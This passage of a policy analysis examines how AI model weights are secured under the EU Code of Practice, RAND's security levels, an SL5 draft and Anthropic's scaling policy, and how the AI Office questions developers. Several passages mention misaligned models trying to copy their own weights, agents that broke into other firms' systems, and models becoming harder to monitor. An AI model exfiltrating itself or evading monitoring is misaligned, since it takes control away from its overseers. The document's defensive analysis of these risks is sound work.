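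RAND's sample quotas are much looser for a model of this size. RAND suggests 1 GB a month per researcher and a maximum of, for example, 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need almost 42 years to take out the 4-bit version, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could send out 600 GB a year and would need only 10 months. A company that copied these figures without checking the combined limit across accounts would be poorly protected against a large breach, even though it would be well protected against a single insider.

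The remaining design is an isolated room where engineers can work with the raw weights on machines without network connections or working ports. Guards keep phones and storage devices out.

At SL3, RAND allows up to 100 people to run their own code under an output limit, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. After its access review, the company in the running example had 8 engineers who could request raw access and 40 who could run their own code beside the weights. Both numbers are within RAND's caps, but the company would reach SL3 only if the 8 worked in an isolated room and the 40 worked under an output limit. Some of RAND's experts considered these caps far too high and wanted to cut access to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or infeasible.

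RAND reports a "heated debate" over output limits. Some experts considered them extremely useful and inexpensive, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limit at SL4 helps to explain the disagreement. Hardware restricts everything that leaves the protected environment, for example to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. In the running example, that is 100 GB a year, or about 25 kilobits per second on average. A research environment might manage with this, but a public service that sends out 3 TB of text a day, the volume Brown and colleagues assumed, would use up its annual allowance in 48 minutes. RAND acknowledges that setting the threshold needs more research.

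### The SL5 draft

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft dated March 2026, begins to turn SL5 into specifications. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with about 100 security engineers and specialists from AI developers, governments and data-centre companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. This first version therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

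The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people who work for years with up to $1 billion and know techniques that the public will discover only much later. It is mainly meant for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that by then a model's value will come increasingly from work inside the company and less from serving customers, so the company will lose less by cutting the model off from the internet.

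The design has two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone is a network that has no connection to the outside world but can link several sites through encrypted lines. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold all the systems that need direct access to the weights, whether for training, inference, fine-tuning or interpretability research. The enclaves run only tested and signed code. AI models run their experiments in the outer zone.

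Each enclave occupies a single facility. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to keep the weights inside even if the other defences fail, and any larger transfer must use encrypted physical media. The draft's limit applies to the enclave's whole boundary, whereas the Code's output limit applies to interfaces.

The single-facility rule is a serious obstacle for companies that spread a training run over several sites. If two sites trained the example model on 10 trillion tokens, at 100 million tokens per step, the run would take 100,000 steps. In conventional training, the sites combine their gradients, another 2 TB, after every step. If a courier carried the drives once a day, the run would take about 274 years. If each site instead worked alone for 1,000 steps between exchanges, 100 trips would be enough, but the two copies of the model would diverge between exchanges and the result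 might be worse.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that distributed training may prove infeasible under this rule or need very different methods. They speculate that daily exchanges on physical media might work during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The alternative is to let the enclaves exchange large amounts of data over the network, but the draft leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against such attackers. Until that is resolved, a developer planning data centres has to choose between one very large site and several sites that may not qualify for SL5.

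The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It has no measures specific to misaligned models, although it mentions the risk that they might try to steal their own weights. The Code goes further on this point, even though the draft is much stricter overall. The draft's isolated network is for development, training and internal use, so it does little to protect copies of the model that serve the public.

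### What both documents take from general standards

Both documents base much of the security around the weights on standards for protecting government information. At SL3, RAND adopts the measures of NIST SP 800-171, which applies to contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified US government data. At SL4, it adds the controls of FedRAMP High, a US programme for government cloud services. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their controls as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, and took many building requirements from US rules for rooms that hold classified material.

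A company that already follows these standards has done some of the work on passwords, patches, logs and guards. It still needs guidance like RAND's for controls specific to weights, such as output limits and restricted research interfaces. Some of the hardware described in that guidance may not be available for years. RAND proposed tamper-proof modules for public services at SL5. These would store the weights, run the model and have no function for releasing the file. RAND knew of no existing implementation in 2024, and Gekker and colleagues still listed such a module as a priority two years later.

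### Whether the list is too weak

Critics could argue that the list assumes attackers who are too weak. The only outside attackers that every Security Goal must include are comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with substantial attack infrastructure but no prior access to the company. The SL5 draft assumes a hundred times as many people and roughly a thousand times the budget. The lack of known thefts by states is weak evidence that none have happened, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

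The list may also be too weak for the attackers it covers. RAND designed SL3 for criminal groups and insiders, and the Code omits several of SL3's measures. The most important omission is the ban on reading the weights directly. Under the Code, a company can keep a small group of engineers who can copy the raw file, so one dishonest engineer could steal the weights.

These points are persuasive against the list alone, but the list is only a minimum. The Security Goal also covers "other expected threat actors", so a company that expects a foreign intelligence agency to target its weights must go beyond the measures in Appendix 4. Every Security Goal also includes insiders, so a company must do more if the listed measures would still let a dishonest engineer steal the weights.

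The Code doesn't define when a state becomes an "expected" attacker, so a company could exclude states and build weaker security. A developer whose model could help make weapons or automate AI research would find this hard to defend, but the company makes the first decision. RAND's levels can't settle the question either, because they are estimates, and some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was too demanding.

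### Whether it works as a minimum

A stricter list would have required measures that companies could not buy. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the isolated storage of SL4, and nobody could achieve SL5. RAND generally recommends that organisations implement one level properly before investing in the next. The Code takes a similar approach, with a common minimum, a Security Goal that rises with a model's capabilities, and permission to introduce measures in stages. It also spares providers the cost of defending against intelligence agencies if no such agency would try to steal their models.

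The text supports this view, but the arrangement works only if someone challenges a weak Security Goal. The Signatory sets the goal and chooses the additional measures, and the AI Office may be the only outsider that sees the full reasoning. In their statement on the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and urged the Commission to change how it recruits technical experts. If the office lacks enough people who can judge a key policy or an output limit, the minimum could become the usual level of protection.

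The AI Office has the means to prevent this. It can ask for the records of key decisions that Signatories keep under Measure 10.1. It can also use the required comparison with RAND to find out which SL3 measures a company lacks and what the company uses instead to stop an insider or a criminal group. A general claim of "alignment with SL3" would not provide this information.

### Whether the named technologies will age

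The Code names TPMs, TEEs, 802.1x and 256-bit security, and such specifics can become outdated within a few years. The TPM is already an awkward choice for large fleets of servers. A company might keep an old measure because the Code lists it, or spend time justifying a better one. RAND says more generally that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's real needs.

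It also describes the opposite risk, that companies follow a flexible framework and remain insecure. Inspectors can check compliance with specific terms. "At least 256-bit security" can be read in more than one way, but it is much harder to evade than "strong encryption" would be.

The structure of Appendix 4 reduces the harm done when its measures become outdated. The objectives name no products, and a Signatory may replace any listed measure that no longer suits it. A recital says that innovations with equal or better results deserve recognition if they are more efficient. If a Signatory keeps using an outdated measure, its mitigations must still meet the Security Goal. Signatories reassess their Frameworks at least every 12 months, and they generally update the Model Reports for their most capable models every six months. The chairs and vice-chairs nevertheless asked the Commission to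 review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in exceptional cases.

Output limits work because frontier models are large, an unstated assumption that may become outdated sooner than any named technology. RAND warns that the limits may stop being practical if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. At 1 Mbit/s, transferring the 2 TB file takes 185 days, but transferring a 20 GB model would take less than two. The measure listed for objective 3 of Appendix 4.3 would still be in place, but it would no longer do much to reduce the risk of exfiltration.

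## What frontier developers report doing

Outsiders can judge a developer's security mainly by what the developer writes about it. Policies describe what a company intends to do and progress reports describe what it claims to have done, but neither proves that a control works. A company that never mentions encryption may still encrypt every copy of its weights, and the Code lets Signatories leave out of their published summaries anything that would weaken their security.

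### Twelve frameworks scored on their promises

After the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

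Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

Weight security falls under "risk treatment", where the median score was 21 percent and the best combination again scored 54 percent. This category covers containment measures, which are controls against someone stealing a model or a model copying itself out. It also covers safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, so the 21 percent does not measure weight security alone.

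The scores measure written commitments. If the company in the running example encrypted all 303 stored copies and kept a perfect registry, but published only a sentence about protecting its weights "appropriately", it would probably score worse than a competitor with a detailed plan it had not carried out. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

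Their findings on wording matter more for Appendix 4. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant decisions, and they tend to promise to develop mitigations rather than name them in advance. Regulators would struggle to check whether a company has kept such a promise. The Code also uses "as appropriate" for encryption and confidential computing, but it defines the term.

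Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several of the controls in Appendix 4 need independent checks. Someone outside the storage team has to compare the registry with the disks, and someone other than the approving manager has to check whether an access review was genuine. Companies whose frameworks don't mention internal auditors may still have them.

Companies also have a legal reason to stay vague. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The law makes public promises more credible, but it may also make them less informative. A company that promises monthly searches of its data halls breaks that promise if it misses a month, but probably wouldn't if it had promised only "regular" searches.

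### Anthropic's plan for itself and its advice to the industry

Anthropic had the highest score and keeps a public record of its policy changes, so its documents are a good test of how much an outsider can learn. The company first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic committed to stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, if a model exceeded a certain capability.

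Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, changed this. The current version, 3.4, in effect since 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

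For weight security, the two sets of measures compare as follows (ASL-3 is Anthropic's third security tier).

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside applications and software updates |
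| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly at RAND's SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | "Moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and central logs of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, with controls that also hold against malicious insiders who have the highest access |

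In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it. In the second, it recommends a level of security that it does not commit to in its own plan. Its ASL-3 protections primarily target sophisticated non-state attackers, while RAND designed SL4 to stop most standard operations by leading state groups. Anthropic's security may be better than it has promised, but outsiders can't hold the company to anything beyond those commitments.

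Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stops to build better defences while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses influence over the outcome. The argument has some force for weights. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, one behind SL4 defences and the other behind SL2 defences. A foreign intelligence agency would steal the second company's weights, so the first company's spending would do little to keep the agency from getting the capability.

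The argument fails when the models differ. A thief who wants the most capable model has no substitute for it, and the leading developer can protect its weights without waiting for others. Better locks and tighter access lists also don't necessarily require a pause in development, although SL4 would slow much research.

Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice* does not lower a developer's security requirements when its rivals have weaker security. The only comparison it makes with other models is to exempt those less capable than a model anyone can download. As a Signatory, Anthropic therefore has to meet its Security Goal even if its competitors neglect theirs. Anthropic also writes that it will use separate documents to address regulation that exceeds or differs from its policy, so the policy is an incomplete guide to what the company has told the AI Office.

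The security research in the third row is part of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company describes the roadmap's items as public goals, not hard commitments, and publicly grades its own progress on them. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had launched its moonshot projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Launching a research project is easier than protecting weights from the best-resourced states, so completing that goal is evidence of effort, and progress on the later goals will be more informative.

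### The insiders left out of the standard

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the insider threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote in its policy. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic put the standard into effect that month with the release of Claude Opus 4.

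The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires every Security Goal to cover insider threats. RAND also counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop. How serious the conflict is depends on which employees count as sophisticated. If the term covered engineers who can request access to the raw file, the standard would not cover the threat from the people best placed to take it. In the running example, these would be the eight engineers who kept the right to request access after the access review.

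Anthropic's standard doesn't cover attacks by skilled employees, but its published plans still include a structured insider-threat programme, separate compartments for sensitive assets and simulated insider attacks. Because of this exclusion, the company can meet its own standard without showing that these measures would stop such an employee. A defender of the exclusion could argue that admitting this limit is more honest than claiming protection nobody has tested.

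Anthropic's advice to the industry is stricter about insiders. It recommends that, once models can automate large-scale research, companies adopt controls that restrict even their chief executive and most privileged technical staff. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to have what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which AI systems search logs of all critical development work for suspicious behaviour by employees and other AI systems. This would help detect theft by insiders, but only after an attempt has begun, and the logs would need protection from the people whose work they record.

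The footnote also shows why change logs are useful. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks that had become weaker over time without a clear justification, and note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weaker commitment unless companies record and explain their revisions. Anthropic recorded the change to this footnote, which people outside the company would otherwise be unlikely to notice a year later.

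### Anthropic's planned controls and the ten objectives

The policy contains little about specific controls for weights. Its row on known weapons refers to "a number of noteworthy security controls" and links to an announcement. Anthropic's October 2024 list of planned ASL-3 safeguards, still on its page of policy updates, is more useful. The company called the list non-binding but wrote that many of the measures were already in place.

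The table below compares that list with the ten objectives. A control counts as specific if a reviewer would know what to look for, and as general if the list names an aim but little that a reviewer could check. For example, "Require a hardware login device, a justification and an employee's approval" is specific because a reviewer can pick one instance of access and ask for records of all three.

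| Objective | Closest control in the October 2024 list | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2(1) Registry of copies | An inventory of software, with none for weights | Not in the list |
| 4.2(2) Copies to unmanaged devices | Manual and automated monitoring of access to weights | General |
| 4.2(3) Encryption in transport and storage | None | Not in the list |
| 4.2(4) Decryption only into non-persistent memory | None | Not in the list |
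| 4.2(5) Confidential computing | None | Not in the list |
| 4.2(6) Physical access | Sweeps for surveillance devices and intruders, and red-teaming of physical security | Specific on inspections, silent on who may enter |
| 4.3(1) Authorised access only | Temporary access with a hardware login device, a justification and an employee's approval | Specific |
| 4.3(2) Review of interfaces | Mandatory review of production code, and security review of infrastructure changes | Specific |
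| 4.3(3) Hardened interfaces | Research tools without direct access to weights | General |
| 4.3(4) Few people with non-hardened access | No persistent, high-privilege access, and the fewest permissions necessary | General, with no number |

The list is strongest on access. Under the Code, a company could give an engineer permanent access, protect it with any second login factor and check it twice a year. Anthropic planned to replace permanent access with time-limited access approved by another employee. By May 2025, it reported using two-party authorisation for weight access as one of more than 100 security controls in its ASL-3 approach. Outsiders still don't know how many people can request access or how long it lasts.

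The same announcement mentions binary allowlisting, which lets a computer run only programs the company has approved. This makes it much harder for an attacker to use a stolen login from a compromised laptop, because the attacker's own tools won't start. It doesn't stop an attacker who misuses an approved program, such as a command-line tool that can copy files.

The gaps in the table have several possible explanations. Anthropic wrote the list nine months before the final Code, so it had no reason to follow the order of Appendix 4. It may also have considered encryption too common to mention. Anthropic has since published a confidential computing design with Pattern Labs, without reporting that it runs its own models that way. It has also introduced the egress limits missing from the October 2024 list, and it may have closed some of the other gaps too.

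It matters less if a developer's public list of controls leaves out encryption than if it leaves out a registry of weight copies or an egress limit. Most readers can assume that a large company encrypts its disks, but they can't guess whether it knows about every copy or how quickly someone could move 2 TB out of its network. Both depend on difficult work that outsiders can't see, so they are the better questions to ask a developer.

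Two of the planned controls also need more detail before anyone could rely on them. The sweeps cover "physical spaces", which may or may not include data centres run by cloud companies. The list also includes decoys, such as fake weights, but no way to test whether intruders would open them.

### Judging other developers by the same test

OpenAI's most concrete statements about weights are about the encryption and storage restrictions it introduced after the Hugging Face incident. These steps fall under objectives that Anthropic's 2024 list leaves out, notably encryption and knowing where copies are. But OpenAI was describing an emergency response for one family of models, which is weak evidence of how it normally protects its other models.

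Anthropic's list is a plan for the whole company, written in calm conditions, while OpenAI's statements describe repairs. Counting the objectives each company mentions would hide this difference. Neither set of documents is evidence about Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI or xAI, whose own frameworks need separate assessment.

To compare developers' statements fairly, a reader should record the date of each one and whether it describes a plan or a control in operation. The reader should then check whether it specifies an attacker, a number or a test. "At most 50 people, none of whom can approve their own request" includes a number and a rule that an auditor could check, whereas "We limit access to weights" includes none of these. The reader should also note which models each statement covers, because a strict rule for the latest public model may not extend to research checkpoints.

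The AI Office can ask developers how they protect any systemic-risk model, even if they have refused to sign the Code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported in late July that Meta still had not signed.

### What the AI Office sees

The Model Report should fill many of the gaps in public documents, because it has to cover all security mitigations and the reasons for any replacements. In the running example, the AI Office would learn that the company keeps its master keys in hardware security modules at two sites. A public summary might mention only "industry-leading encryption", and the company might not have to publish one.

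The AI Office may still not see how every model is secured. A Signatory submits the Model Report before placing a model on the market, but Commitment 6 covers its weights throughout the model's lifecycle, including development. A research model that never reaches the market may therefore never have its own Model Report, even if it is more capable than the company's products and has fewer safeguards. The company-wide Framework describes security for each risk tier at a high level, so it wouldn't show where one research team keeps its checkpoints.

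A company may also write one report for several models if their risks and mitigations can't be understood separately, and it may refer to information it has already sent. Readers of a combined report have to check whether a control described for one model covers the others. Small and mid-sized companies may give less detail to reflect their limited capacity. Weights are worth just as much to a thief when a small company owns them, so the AI Office would have good reason to ask such a company for more detail on security than on other parts of the report.

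All of these documents come from the developers themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society organisations criticise how the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims. Their examples are computing power and evaluation results, but the argument applies equally to a claim that only eight people can request the raw file.

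### The first information requests

Within weeks of gaining its new enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, dates the requests to 24 August 2026. The legal news site Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late, because Euractiv had already reported on the requests on 26 August.

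One group of requests, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright, and the other concerned safety and security. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know whether developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. She said the central concern was how they prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model.

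The question closely matches the Code, which lists physical protection as objective 6 of Appendix 4.2 and counts AI models among insider threats. The requests also covered how much access outside evaluators get and how developers monitor a model after its release. Virkkunen gave more detail on 9 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

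It is less clear how binding the first requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that nobody has to answer a simple request about AI systems, although a false answer can lead to a fine. For general-purpose models, it treats such requests as legally binding and says that ignoring one can lead to a fine. According to Euractiv, if a company fails to reply, the Commission sends a second request before the company risks a fine.

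The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its safety requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked if they had received one. By October, a cash.ch headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

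Both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents that it judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin relayed but could not verify. If the report is right, it is the only public indication so far of how the office views developers' documentation. It doesn't identify which part fell short, so it isn't evidence that weight security was the problem.

### The replies and the questions of November

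By 9 November, all the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). The Commission has not disclosed their answers. In October, its spokesman Thomas Regnier claimed that the rules had already forced providers to hand over information, but he declined to give details (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

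The AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred in recent months, which of them affected Europe, which models caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. A Commission spokesperson said the question about practices included changes to security, according to Uuk's summary of a report in Rapporteur. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

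The answers to these questions could matter for weights. The AI Office should be able to learn which copies OpenAI's agents could reach from a full account of what the company changed after the summer and why, though the public may never see that account.

Virkkunen also gave a reason to distrust any public count of weight thefts. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported serious incidents, as the Act requires. But in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company that misses an agent breaking into another firm could also miss one copying model weights, and that theft would not appear in incident reports or the press.

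News reports differ on whether the AI Office has opened an investigation. In October, Constantin, following Euronews, described the Commission as investigating both companies. In November, Virkkunen was more cautious, calling information requests the first step and investigations a possible later one. Legally, an information request does not mean that the Commission suspects a particular breach of the Act.

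### What the AI Office can check for itself

If the answers are unsatisfactory, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. A regulation in force since 10 August, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), governs how the Commission evaluates models, appoints independent experts and runs proceedings that may end in a fine. It also covers the technical means a provider must use to give access to its model.

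Evaluating a model through prompts can show that it could help with cyberattacks, and therefore that its weights are worth stealing. But the AI Office needs records, interviews or tests on the company's own systems to find out who can read the raw weight file or whether the key service accepts an outdated version of the loading program.

The AI Office may find it even harder to get access to buildings. Mondaq lists inspections of premises and interviews among the powers over certain AI systems but does not mention them for general-purpose models. If that list is complete, the Office must rely on photographs, entry logs and auditors' reports to check whether unauthorised people can enter a data hall. It could also ask for the results of a recent physical red-team exercise, which are more informative than a description of the locks.

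Employees are another source of information. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer who knows that forgotten checkpoints are missing from the registry can now tell the AI Office directly. This is particularly valuable for weight security because a false count of copies could look convincing on paper.

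The AI Office also needs people who can assess what it receives. It has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, not many more than the 100 that the Code's chairs wanted for its AI safety unit alone. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers the office far too small for the risks. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, which makes an early shortage of specialists more harmful.

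On 9 October, the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. It listed the topics as loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The first two bear on whether a company would notice its own model copying the weights. Most of the panel's members come from universities, so their advice can supplement the AI Office's expertise but can't replace engineers who have run a large key-management service.

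### Whether the Act covers research models

A legal dispute could limit all of these powers. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing, and four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, also argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees, and Regnier argued that it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

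That answer addresses agents that break into other companies' systems, and it applies less well to the theft of weights. If an AI agent copied its own weights to a server abroad, the provider would clearly have lost control of the model. But if a criminal group stole a research checkpoint from a data centre in the United States, the model's behaviour would not have caused the loss, and the effect on the European market might not be visible until someone used the stolen file.

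The Code covers more than the Act does on the critics' reading, because Signatories commit to protecting weights throughout the entire lifecycle. But the Code is voluntary, and fines depend on the Act. If the critics are right, a Signatory that protects a research checkpoint poorly would break its commitment but not necessarily the law. The AI Office could still object to the security of any model the company already sells. Companies often use the same staff, storage and key service to protect released and research models, so the company might have to improve the protection of its research models too.
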